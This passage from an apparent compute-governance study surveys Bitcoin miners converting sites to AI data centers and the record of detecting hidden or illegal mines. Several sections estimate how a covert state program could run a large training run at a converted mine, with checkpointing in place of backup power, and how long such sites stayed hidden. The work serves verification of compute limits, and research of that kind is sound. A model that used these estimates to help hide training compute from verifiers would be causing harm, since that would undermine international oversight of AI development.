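In early 2025, IREN had three mining sites in British Columbia (Prince George, Mackenzie and Canal Flats) and a much larger one at Childress, Texas. That May, it told investors that its hash rate would reach 50 EH/s by the end of June, five times the level of a year before, and that it would then stop expanding its mines for a time. It was already building Horizon 1 at Childress, a liquid-cooled hall with a computing load of 50 MW and racks of up to 200 kW, which it expected to deliver by the end of the year.

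In British Columbia, the company reused its mining halls, replacing the mining machines with air-cooled GPU servers. For dense, liquid-cooled racks, it put up new buildings at Prince George and, on a larger scale, at Childress, where the Horizon halls draw on power the site had secured for mining.

By August 2025, IREN was retrofitting Prince George and expanding to only 10,000 GPUs across the company. The Microsoft contract followed in November. It is worth $9.7 billion over five years and places GB300 chips in Horizons 1 to 4, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. IREN then raised its target to 140,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

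Customers soon became interested in the old halls as well. On its February 2026 call, IREN said that large cloud companies and AI firms were increasingly looking at air-cooled GPUs because they could have them running sooner. In May, IREN (2026) announced a $3.4 billion contract under which Nvidia will rent air-cooled Blackwell GPUs in 60 MW of existing halls at Childress. The GPUs are due to start running in early 2027, at least eight months after the contract. A footnote to the same results shows that IREN planned about 74,000 GPUs for British Columbia and Childress, not counting Microsoft's.

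Horizon 1 took longer. IREN delivered it in August 2026, about eight months after its original target and at least 15 months after construction began. Microsoft signed its contract in the middle of that period, so changes to suit the customer may explain part of the delay. That August, IREN (2026) reported that it was testing Horizon 2 and still building Horizons 3 and 4.

According to its August results, IREN plans to add liquid-cooled GPUs at all three British Columbia sites in 2027 to use "power headroom", so the air-cooled servers in the old halls will leave some of the grid connections' capacity unused. A $2.4 billion loan covers 90% of the GPU spending for the air-cooled expansion at Mackenzie, a former mine, which implies about $2.7 billion for the chips there. IREN also wrote off $638.8 million in the year to June, mostly on mining machines it had retired.

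IREN's average hash rate fell from 45.3 EH/s in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.8 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's quarterly filing, as reported in The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). The filing sets a target of 31 December 2026 for IREN to substantially complete its move away from mining, with a little mining continuing through 2027.

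Even if every retired machine had been as efficient as the S23 Hyd, the fall in hash rate would have freed about 350 MW. Older machines use more power for the same hash rate, so it probably freed more than 500 MW. Horizon 1 and the three Canadian sites could take up only about 235 MW of that, so much of the freed power was probably unused, pending GPU installation. IREN had already told investors in May that it was removing miners before the GPUs arrived and began generating revenue. A site under conversion can spend months without mining or running AI workloads.

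The last stage ran late partly because of the network inside the halls. IREN had planned to have GPUs earning more than $4 billion a year in place by the end of 2026. Kollmann's *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples* reports that the company has moved that target to January 2027, and possibly the end of February, because of a design change that a customer requested and the timing of suppliers. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call, identifies the customer as Microsoft, which wanted a different network design to serve the newest AI models. IREN's co-chief executive called the extra cost trivial, so even a cheap change to the wiring between chips can delay billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

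These changes are expensive. wallstreet-online's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* reports that IREN plans to spend $15 billion on data centers and hardware in the rest of its financial year, which ends in June 2027, and has not yet secured $6 billion of that.

If all 140,000 GPUs were GB300s, their rated performance would equal roughly 300,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. One mining company's sites could therefore support a training run that exceeds the highest proposed limit, if someone supplied the chips. IREN's conversion has taken more than a year even with public financing and Nvidia's cooperation, which a covert program would not have.

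### What a state that only trains could leave out

IREN builds for customers who pay for reliability, and its air-cooled halls show that an owner can convert a mine without demolishing it. Training runs can also pause. Everhem, which gives the strict version of the commercial view, argues that they cannot, so an AI site needs two power paths, batteries, and generators that start within seconds. It also argues that an owner who wants to convert a mine should demolish it and start again.

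Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the running totals used to adjust it. After a failure, the chips load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since then. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024 and reported that unexpected failures, mostly from faulty hardware, interrupted the run about every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A cluster that can recover from this many failures can also recover from some power cuts.

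The loss from an unreliable supply is easy to estimate. The 91-billion-parameter model from a run of 10^24 FLOP would have a checkpoint of about 1.5 terabytes, which takes two and a half minutes to save at 10 gigabytes per second. Saving more often wastes time, and saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × time between interruptions)

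With one power cut a day, this gives about 85 minutes between saves. Saving then takes up 3% of the time, repeated work another 3%, and restarting about 2% if each restart takes half an hour. Everhem expects a mine to be running 90 to 95% of the time. Combined with the 8% lost to saving, repeated work and restarting, that would make a run 14 to 21% longer, so the 39-day run on a thousand H100s would take 45 to 47 days. A covert program could easily accept this delay and would not need the generators.

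Commercial operators have also been cutting back on backup power. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, reports that GPU clusters in countries with reliable grids often run without enough diesel generators to carry the full load, which makes each megawatt significantly cheaper. IBM went further when it had to fit a cluster into an existing data center that had only about half the power and cooling the cluster needed. It bypassed the battery backup and spare power circuits, which increased the available power by about 70%. The building also had no water supply for the heat exchangers IBM normally used, so its engineers sealed every gap in the racks to stop hot air leaking back to the intakes.

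IBM started with a data center, a better building than most mines, but its experience shows how much a training site can do without.

Operators still keep batteries and generators for storage, network switches and job schedulers, because a power cut in the middle of a save can corrupt the data. These systems use a small part of the total power. Cooling also needs protection, because although a site-wide power cut stops the chips from producing heat, the chips in a 130 kW rack overheat very quickly if only the pumps fail. Applied Digital's North Dakota building stores 360,000 gallons of chilled water so that cooling can continue through an outage.

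Repeated sudden shutdowns also wear out equipment, and some parts fail when the power returns and the machines heat up again. A commercial operator can order replacements, but a covert program whose chips came from outside the tracked supply might struggle to replace failed ones. That would give it a reason to buy more backup power than the lost time alone would justify.

A secret cluster needs fast links and cooling as much as a commercial one does. Without enough cooling, chips slow down or shut off. The cluster can more easily do without the extreme density of the newest racks. Air-cooled servers with eight GPUs each have their fastest links inside the server and connect to one another by optical cable, which can run the length of a hall. The operator can therefore put only one or two servers in each rack to stay under the 30 kW limit. This takes more floor space, but a large mine has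 plenty. At two servers per rack, a thousand H100s would fill about 63 racks drawing roughly 20 kW each.

This arrangement gives up the 72-chip racks, which suit the largest models best, and it becomes harder to manage as the cluster grows. Tens of thousands of chips spread thinly over several sheds would need long cables and more switches, which adds parts that can fail. A program that large would probably build new halls on the mine's existing power connection, as IREN did at Childress. Its designers would also have to plan for rising rack power, since Smolaks expects Nvidia to ship racks of more than 500 kW by the end of 2027, well above the 200 kW for which IREN designed Horizon 1.

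## What have mining companies built for AI so far?

IREN buys GPUs and rents out their computing power, but most other mining companies that have moved into AI offer colocation, renting out powered and cooled space where tenants install their own computers. By late 2026, six owners of mining sites had about 760 MW running for AI tenants and had signed leases for about 4,200 MW. Most of these figures count only the power that reaches the computers (critical IT load), not cooling or electrical losses.

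### Why miners moved

Bitcoin's software halves the reward for a new block about every four years. In April 2024 the reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin, and in early 2028 it should fall to about 1.56. Miners as a group now receive about 450 new bitcoin a day, however many machines they run. Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) puts the price of bitcoin at roughly $126,000 at its October 2025 record and near $65,000 in late July 2026, so the daily reward's value fell from about $57 million to $29 million.

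Some miners switched off their machines, which left a larger share of the rewards for the rest. The network's hash rate in early August was about 17% below its October peak (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases*), but that drop was far too small to make up for the fall in bitcoin's price. Excluding transaction fees, an Antminer S23 Hyd would have earned about $30 a day at the peak and $19 in the summer of 2026. Business Today's *Bitcoin miners ditch crypto roots as AI drives 70% of revenue* (2026) cites estimates that gross margins in Bitcoin mining fell from above 90% in 2021 to around 60%.

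AI tenants pay more for the same power. A megawatt of mining brings in about $1.1 million a year. Electricity at 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.4 million to $0.9 million of that, leaving $0.2 million to $0.7 million for everything else, including new machines. VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) assumes that a landlord earns $1.5 million a year per megawatt of computing load after running costs. Hut 8 (2026) expects about $1.9 million per megawatt from a lease it signed in the third quarter. A landlord needs roughly 1.5 MW of grid power for each megawatt of computing load, so an AI lease earns $1.0 million to $1.3 million a year per megawatt of grid connection.

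The landlord has to spend much more first. VanEck, an investment firm that may hold shares in these companies, estimates that a new AI building costs $10 million to $12 million per megawatt and returns 12 to 15% a year. That return is attractive only if the company can borrow cheaply, which a former miner can do when a large, creditworthy tenant has signed a lease for 10 to 20 years. In several cases where the tenant was a smaller firm, Google has guaranteed part of the rent.

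### CoreWeave

CoreWeave started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum on Nvidia graphics cards. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates its move away from mining to 2022, when crypto prices fell and the company bought thousands of GPUs for the AI boom, while Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Files for IPO* puts it around 2019 or 2020.

CoreWeave seems to have shifted gradually from Ethereum mining to AI. The Block reports, from the prospectus CoreWeave filed before listing its shares in 2025, that the company was already selling access to AI chips before the Merge, but that mining still brought in $9.7 million of its $15.8 million revenue in 2022.

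That mining revenue gives a rough limit on how many cards CoreWeave had. It averaged about $38,000 a day until the Merge, while all Ethereum miners together earned more than $20 million a day. CoreWeave therefore had less than 0.2% of the network's computing power, or fewer than about 30,000 cards of average speed. Even if all of them had been RTX 3080s using their tensor cores, their combined peak speed would have been less than that of 4,000 H100s.

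CoreWeave's revenue then rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). By the end of 2024, the company had more than 360 MW of active power, enough for about a quarter of a million H100s. Even if it had kept all its old mining cards, they could have supplied less than 2% of that computing power.

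CoreWeave paid for much of the rest with borrowed money, raising $12.9 billion in asset-backed debt by the end of 2024 (Fortune, 2025). According to Lockwood's online profile of the company, it buys whole GPU clusters from makers such as Dell and rents them out for about four years at a time, collecting 15 to 25% of the price in advance. CoreWeave probably learned how to run large numbers of GPUs from mining, but its growth depended on new data-center chips.

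### Core Scientific

CoreWeave rented many of its buildings from Core Scientific. Core Scientific was one of the largest Bitcoin miners in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after the price of bitcoin collapsed and power costs rose. It kept mining while it restructured its debts, and left bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it signed a 12-year contract with CoreWeave for 200 MW, and further contracts brought the total to about 590 MW by early 2025.

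In July 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, for about $9 billion. Weiss (2025), in *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*, presented the deal as a model for other struggling miners. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October, and the company is still independent.

Delivery was slow at first. Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 120 MW at the start of 2026, a year and a half after the first large contract, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The company reported 395 MW at the end of June (Core Scientific, 2026) and 485 MW at the end of September (Core Scientific, November 2026). The last 105 MW, at Dalton, Georgia, should be ready in early 2027, according to *Core Scientific Aktie* (2026), a German stock report. That would be more than two and a half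 years after the first contract was signed.

Colocation rose from 11% of Core Scientific's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 92% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue* (2026).

The next customer is AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. In July 2026 AMD and the miner announced 15-year leases for about 530 MW at five sites, with the first space due in the first half of 2027 and the last by the end of 2028. The announced total of up to 2.5 GW includes about 1.9 GW that AMD has an exclusive right to reserve but has not yet reserved.

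Even the 530 MW is not fully financed. Core Scientific expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or about $6 billion in all. In November its managers said the company had put in its own share and was still working on the loans.

Core Scientific has firm plans to stop mining, though its July quarterly filing and its finance chief described the timing differently. In the filing, quoted by Protos (2026), the company expected its hosted mining (running other owners' machines for a fee) to end by 31 December 2026, while it would "continue to wind down" mining for itself. CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026) reports that the finance chief said on the November earnings call that all mining would end by December. The company then had nearly 50% fewer mining machines online than at the end of 2025.

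### TeraWulf, Hut 8, Cipher and Galaxy

Four other owners of mining sites have signed large AI leases since late 2024. The table shows their status in November 2026, plus a lease that Hut 8 added on 1 December. Fluidstack runs AI clusters for others, and Core42 is an AI and cloud company from Abu Dhabi.

| Owner and site | Tenant | Contracted | Running | Lease signed | Remaining delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
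| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | Core42 and Fluidstack | 440 MW | 102 MW | Fluidstack: August 2025 | Late 2026 and 2027 |
| TeraWulf, Justified, Kentucky | Anthropic | 401 MW | 0 | July 2026 | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack | 245 MW | 0 | December 2025 | From spring 2027 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas | Not disclosed | 704 MW | 0 | 2026, in two parts | From summer 2027 and spring 2028 |
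| Hut 8, site not disclosed | Unnamed AI developer | About 200 MW of grid power | 0 | December 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | Amazon Web Services | 300 MW including cooling | 18 MW | By November 2025 | In phases |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | 300 MW including cooling | 0 | Third quarter of 2025 | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Galaxy, Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | 526 MW | 133 MW | From March 2025 | From spring 2027 |

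TeraWulf (2025) reported that its Lake Mariner site had 245 MW of mining capacity and only 22.5 MW of AI capacity in September 2025, and that Fluidstack's space would be ready in phases through 2026. A year later, TeraWulf (2026) expected one of the two remaining buildings to start earning rent by the end of the year and the other to begin delivery in early 2027, so the last building will miss the original date. TeraWulf's mining revenue fell 69% in a year, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026).

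Hut 8 has the most leased capacity of the four companies, but none of it is running yet. At River Bend, it has finished the foundations and steel frames of four halls and switched on the substation. At Beacon Point, it is still laying foundations.

Cipher signed a lease with Amazon in late 2025 and promised to deliver 300 MW at Black Pearl between July and the end of 2026 (Cipher Mining, 2025). It delivered the first 18 MW in August. MarketBeat's *Cipher Mining Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that the company counted this as two months early because Amazon had asked for a change to the lease. But the 2025 announcement scheduled deliveries to start in July, and at that time the second phase was still at the foundation and steel stage.

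As late as August, Cipher expected rent from its Barber Lake site to start in October. In September the company, now called Cipher Digital, announced a new schedule running into early 2027, which it attributed to change orders and the tenant's evolving requirements. Cipher will pay the first $359.3 million of the cost overrun, and the tenant will reimburse half of anything above that as extra rent. Asianet Newsable's *CIFR Stock Drops After Q3 Revenue Miss* reports that the company now has designs 30 to 60% complete before it signs a lease.

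Galaxy Digital, a crypto finance company, is the exception in meeting its schedule. It bought Helios, then a 180 MW Bitcoin mine, for $65 million in 2022, according to CoinTurk's *Galaxy, Teksas'taki Helios tesisinde CoreWeave'e 15 yıllık kiralama kapsamında ilk yapay zeka* (2026). In October 2025 it promised to deliver CoreWeave's first 133 MW in the first half of 2026, and Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes Phase I of Its Helios Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that it did. Another 830 MW of approved power at the campus still has no tenant, according to Asianet Newsable's *Galaxy Digital Stock Surges After Quarterly Earnings Crush Estimates*.

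### How much of the leased capacity is running

According to press reports in February 2026, 14 listed miners had about 11 GW of power online and 30 GW planned. Those figures must cover grid power for all uses, not just AI, because the industry still had well under 1 GW of AI capacity running months later.

The often-repeated figure that miners have built a quarter of the capacity they leased comes from VanEck's June report, which used data from 4 June. VanEck expected the share to fall, because new contracts would add capacity that miners would not finish before 2027 or 2028. The figure was already out of date when Bizouati-Kennedy repeated it in August, because miners had since signed four more leases worth about $44 billion.

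Bernstein, an investment research firm, gave a lower figure on 23 July. Sandmark reports that, by the firm's count, former miners had signed deals for about 7.5 GW of grid power and had delivered around 600 MW. That was 12% of the contracted computing load, which implies a total of about 5,000 MW. The companies' own mid-July figures were slightly higher, with Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Galaxy alone running 672 MW, or 13%.

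Company reports add up to 763 MW by late 2026. Core Scientific had 485 MW running, Galaxy 133, TeraWulf 102 and Cipher 18. Riot Platforms, another large miner, said it had delivered 25 MW to AMD at Rockdale, Texas, according to Money Morning's *A Bitcoin Miner Just Locked a $9.1 Billion AI Lease* (2026). These companies and Hut 8 had contracts for about 4,200 MW, so about 18% was running, or 9% without Core Scientific. The contract total counts Cipher at Bernstein's figure of 493 MW and leaves out Hut 8's December lease.

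This sum excludes IREN, which owns its chips, and Applied Digital, a former host of mining machines with the largest order book (1,410 MW in July). It also excludes the many mines whose private owners don't publish accounts.

The 763 MW could power about 700,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, those H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, in about eight weeks. The actual chips are mostly newer and faster, but they belong to several tenants with their own uses for them.

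Much of the remaining 82% depends on money and permits. VanEck estimates that the group needs about $50 billion more than it has for its near-term building plans. In July, New York began a one-year pause on permits for new data centers above 50 MW. In Texas, where all of Cipher's sites are, the newly elected governor wants to pause construction of new data centers, according to *Cipher Digital Aktie* (2026). The paper found no evidence on whether that would affect projects already under way.

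### Old halls, new halls and the tenants' chips

Riot's work for AMD is the clearest example of reusing an old mining site. VanEck estimates that the work costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, about a third of the price of a new building, because Riot could reuse existing infrastructure. Riot signed the lease in January 2026 and had delivered the first 25 MW by August.

That is a small project by commercial standards, but large enough to matter for the lower limits. A space with 25 MW of computing load would hold about 23,000 H100s, which would do 10^25 FLOP in 17 days at 30% utilization. Construction would cost less than $100 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

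Galaxy's first phase at Helios shows that reusing an old mine doesn't always save money. Blockworks' *Galaxy posts $505M profit as trading and asset gains surge* (2025) gives a budget of $1.7 billion for the 133 MW, or almost $13 million per megawatt, more than VanEck's figure for a new building. Galaxy calls only the second phase greenfield development, so the first presumably reused at least part of the old mine. Core Scientific says it is repurposing its remaining mining sites, yet its AMD leases cost as much per megawatt as new construction. It must be keeping mainly the land and the grid connection.

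Most of the capacity still to come is in new buildings. These include River Bend, Beacon Point, the second phase of Helios, and a 191 MW development that Riot will build at Rockdale for an AI lab that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Some of the new buildings are not at old mines. TeraWulf never mined at Justified, and it acquired a second Kentucky campus for AI in 2026. These companies now look for grid power wherever they can get it, not only at their old mines.

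None of the large projects runs on former mining hardware. HIVE and Hut 8 tried renting out their old Ethereum cards, but that business was tiny compared with the leases to AI tenants. IREN buys its GPUs new, and the landlords' tenants bring their own chips. A verifier who inspected a landlord's books would therefore find the power, the rent and the tenant's name, but would have to ask the tenant how many chips were in the hall. Some sites' tenants have not been publicly named.

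VanEck's earlier article *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue* claimed that suitable mines could have GPUs running in less than a year, against more than four years for a new site. The first part of a project often does start operating within a year of the contract. Riot needed at most seven months for its 25 MW, Cipher nine months for its 18 MW, and TeraWulf eleven months for about the first 42 MW for Fluidstack. Larger blocks take longer. Galaxy needed about 15 months for 133 MW, Barber Lake will take 15 to 18 months if Cipher keeps to its new schedule, and Core Scientific needed 27 months to reach 485 MW.

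Hut 8's December lease would be a much faster case, since Hut 8 plans to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing. The lease covers about 200 MW of grid power that is already connected. Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* reports that Hut 8's own mining subsidiary, American Bitcoin, has received notice to move about 200 MW of machines within 45 days. That matches the capacity of the new lease, though Hut 8 has not named the lease's site. This will also be the first AI building whose construction Hut 8 manages itself, and the company has not published a budget.

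## Where is mining done, and how well have illegal mines stayed hidden?

Most of the mines that companies have converted for AI are in the United States and Canada, and their owners publish financial accounts. About 60% of Bitcoin mining happens in other countries, some of which ban it. The best public evidence on how long a large computing load can stay hidden comes from analysts' attempts to locate that mining and governments' attempts to stop it.

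### How analysts locate mines

The Bitcoin network does not record where mining machines are. Each machine connects to a mining pool, and only the pool's operator learns its internet address. *Methodology*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes how the Centre used these addresses to build a world map of mining. Each participating pool grouped its members' addresses by country and sent Cambridge only the totals. Cambridge combined them and assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. Three or four pools took part at a time, and they handled 32 to 38% of the hash rate.

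Cambridge's map can misplace miners because it relies on their IP addresses. If a miner connects through a VPN, which passes traffic through a computer somewhere else, the pool records the wrong location. The map persistently showed about 3% of the world's mining in Germany and about 2% in Ireland, though Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country. One pool's figures for the Chinese province of Zhejiang were so distorted that the researchers spread them over other provinces.

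The map stops in January 2022, and Cambridge Judge Business School now treats it as a historical record. Cambridge has since surveyed mining firms directly, which introduces a different bias. The 49 firms that answered in 2024 ran 48% of the network and reported 75.4% of their activity in the United States, while another estimate put the American share at 36%. The survey collected no data from China. Cambridge expects to publish a second survey in late 2026, covering a little more than half of the network, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

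The most recent country figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says that the service combines pool data with data on mining machine sales and the firmware miners install. A miner who hides an address may still show up in the sales data. But Luxor gives one rounded number per country, with no range, and outsiders cannot check how it weights the three sources.

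The table below shows estimates for the third quarter of 2026 from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). The power column is a rough conversion from hash rate at about 20 MW per EH/s. That rate is based on Cambridge's preliminary estimate for December 2025 of 190 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 22 GW, when the hash rate was about 1,066 EH/s. Countries with older machines would use more power per EH/s.

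| Country | Share of hash rate | Hash rate | Approximate power | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.7% | 345 EH/s | 7 GW | Rules vary by state |
| Russia | 17.2% | 162 EH/s | 3.3 GW | Legal, with regional bans |
| China | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | 2.3 GW | Banned since 2021 |
| Paraguay | 4.7% | 44 EH/s | 0.9 GW | Hydropower from a state-owned dam |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.0% | 28 EH/s | 0.6 GW | State-backed |
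| Oman | 2.8% | 26 EH/s | 0.5 GW | State-backed |
| Canada | 2.6% | 24 EH/s | 0.5 GW | Rules vary by province |
| Ethiopia | 2.4% | 23 EH/s | 0.5 GW | State fund seeking ownership stakes |
| Indonesia | 1.8% | 17 EH/s | 0.3 GW | Rules vary by region |
| Norway | 1.7% | 16 EH/s | 0.3 GW | Policy against new sites |
| Kazakhstan | 1.6% | 15 EH/s | 0.3 GW | Crackdown on illegal operators |
| Venezuela | 0.6% | 6 EH/s | 0.1 GW | Banned, but the state mines |
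| Iran | 0.2% | 2 EH/s | 0.04 GW | State-linked |

A training run of 10^27 FLOP completed within a year takes about 150 MW. Every country in the table except Venezuela and Iran has more than that at its mines, though spread over many sites. The amount of power at a country's mines is therefore a poor way to tell whether it could cheat.

### Counting mines in the United States

The United States has the most mining and, among the three largest mining countries, the most public information about it, but its government still has no complete list of mining sites. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, had identified 137 sites by early 2024. Its staff searched trade publications, company reports, news articles and the internet, and used mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress (EIA, *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency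 mining operations*, 2024).

The 10,275 MW total usually given with this count covers only the 101 sites whose maximum power the EIA could establish, which average about 100 MW each. The other 36 sites would add an unknown amount. The EIA knew both the location and capacity of only 52 sites, in 21 states.

The EIA lists three obstacles to tracking mines. Mines range from a single workstation to a hall with 100,000 machines, so they are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers. They move when they find cheaper power. And when the agency does find a mine, it often cannot learn how much power the mine uses.

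In a few cases the EIA had better evidence than press reports. American power plants must report their output, and the EIA found that generation at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply after miners moved in during 2021. The same check would work on an AI cluster fed directly by a power plant, if the plant's owner reported honestly.

The US Energy Information Administration planned a compulsory monthly survey for 2024 but dropped it after a legal challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still relied on the 2024 count for the United States and on Cambridge's figures from December 2021 for the rest of the world. It warned that the map of American sites was incomplete. Most of the owners had no particular reason to hide their sites, so a verifier with only public information should expect to have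 more trouble finding sites that a state wanted to hide.

### States that mine for themselves

Some governments mine cryptocurrency themselves, which brings them closer to the position of a state running a covert program. Venezuela is the clearest case. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that its hash rate then rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s. Luxor's report on the country explains that the state operates the overwhelming majority of the machines, using power that the grid cannot deliver to customers, while officials shut down private miners who strain the residential supply.

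Iran's mining industry is also linked to the state. Philpot describes it as a way of turning subsidized energy into bitcoin despite sanctions. The country's estimated hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy infrastructure in late February 2026, and it had not recovered by the summer. An AI cluster on the same grid would have lost power too.

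State money and energy supported years of mining growth in the United Arab Emirates and Oman. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025, but its sovereign fund, Ethiopian Investment Holdings, is pursuing direct stakes in new facilities. All the machines in these five countries together make up 9% of the network and draw about 1.7 GW, and the state-run share is smaller.

Bhutan's program is much smaller but is the best example of a state keeping its mining quiet. Druk Holding and Investments, the kingdom's sovereign fund, began mining with hydropower around 2019 without announcing it. Forbes reported the program in April 2023, after the fund's name appeared in the bankruptcy filings of two crypto lenders, and soon afterward located several sites with satellite images. Customs figures also showed a jump in imports of computer hardware. The following year, miners in Cambridge's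 survey reported 1.35% of their activity in Bhutan, or about 100 MW.

Bhutan's program stayed out of the press for about four years. A covert AI program could probably expect less time, because Bhutan was not violating any agreement and foreign intelligence agencies had little reason to look for its mines. Financial records first revealed that the mines existed, and satellite images were useful once reporters knew which small country to search.

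### China after the 2021 ban

China hosted about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019. On 21 May 2021, a committee of its cabinet called for a crackdown on mining and trading. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang acted first, and Sichuan ordered its mines to shut on 19 June, according to Lin's magazine feature *The Other Side of America's AI Boom*. The government cited concerns about financial stability and energy conservation, and called the industry "extremely harmful" (Morris 2022). By the end of August, the United States had the largest share of mining, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). China's share had already been declining sharply before the crackdown, as Rauchs had found earlier that year.

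A VPN does not affect the network's total hash rate, which fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, less than a third of the level it regained by December. A single day's estimate is noisy, but a fall that large means most Chinese machines did stop.

Cambridge's map then showed no mining in China in July and August, followed by 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a real comeback within a month as unlikely, since miners would have needed longer to find or build untraceable sites. It suggests instead that many had kept mining behind foreign VPNs, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Some machines that stopped in June may also have restarted by September, and the pool data cannot distinguish them from machines that never stopped. Either way, the map's zero was wrong for at least part of the summer,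 when miners had most reason to hide.

China's share of Bitcoin's hashrate was still 21% in January 2022. Hashrate Index put it at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 3 GW at 20 MW per EH/s. *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Channels TV, cites an estimate of 15 to 20% from the data company CryptoQuant. Reuters' sources attributed the recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data center construction in some energy-rich provinces.

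Machine sales support these estimates. The mining-machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024 (Spirkovski, 2025, *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*). Some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, but most probably didn't, since Canaan could have sold to foreign miners directly.

Analysts knew the mines existed but not where they were. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (October 2025) reported that people in the mining machine trade repeatedly named Xinjiang as a location, and that brokers had been sending large batches of machines there. The region covers 1.6 million square kilometers, and the newsletter could not confirm the reports. It also repeated rumors of police raids there.

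Two months later the authorities shut down roughly 400,000 machines in Xinjiang, according to index.vn (2026), which summarizes a Hashrate Index update. At 3 kW each, those machines would have drawn about 1.2 GW. But Hashrate Index's estimate for China fell by only about 20 EH/s that winter. That would be 50 TH/s per machine, the speed of a model from around 2019. The machines may have been that old, many may have resumed mining elsewhere, or the reported shutdown figure may be exaggerated. China still had an estimated 115 EH/s in mid-2026, after further enforcement in Xinjiang.

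China's illegal mines survived for more than four years largely because people who knew about them did nothing. The company that runs a grid cannot miss a 1.2 GW load in one region, so the mines' survival does not prove that gigawatts of computing can be hidden. Hashrate Index calls the Chinese operations "underground and semi-tolerated", and local officials with surplus power to sell had good reason to tolerate them. This should worry a verifier more than clever concealment would, because a national government would protect its own covert program in the same way.

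Outsiders knew about China's mining because every mine has to connect to a pool and because three companies make nearly all the machines. An AI cluster does not need to report its work to anyone abroad, so a verifier would lose the pool data and have only the evidence from hardware purchases.

### Illegal mines in other countries

Malaysia has published the most useful numbers on small sites. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that illegal miners at 13,827 premises had cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020. At a tariff of roughly 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, those losses equal about 10 million megawatt-hours, or an average draw of about 200 MW. The average per site is only about 740 megawatt-hours, about what 24 mining machines use in a year.

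These miners typically bypassed their meters, so the utility could find them by comparing the power leaving a transformer with the power its customers' meters recorded. Officials also flew drones with thermal cameras over shops and houses and followed up on neighbors' complaints about noise. The ministry's total does not show how long each site had run, but it is consistent with operators running 24 machines for a year and then moving.

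Estimates of illegal mining in Iran differ widely, which shows how uncertain all such figures are. In August 2025 the head of Tehran's electricity distributor said that the country had 427,000 mining machines, more than 95% of them unlicensed, and that they drew over 1,400 MW. Philpot's estimate for that summer was 7 EH/s, which would take about 140 MW with machines of average efficiency. Even if the machines were very old, that would explain only part of the gap. Miners under sanctions have a strong reason to disguise their addresses, so the pool data probably miss many of them. Officials facing blackouts also have a reason to blame miners. Iran's grid company has also relied on informers, and in 2024 it offered one million tomans, about $20, for each illegal machine reported.

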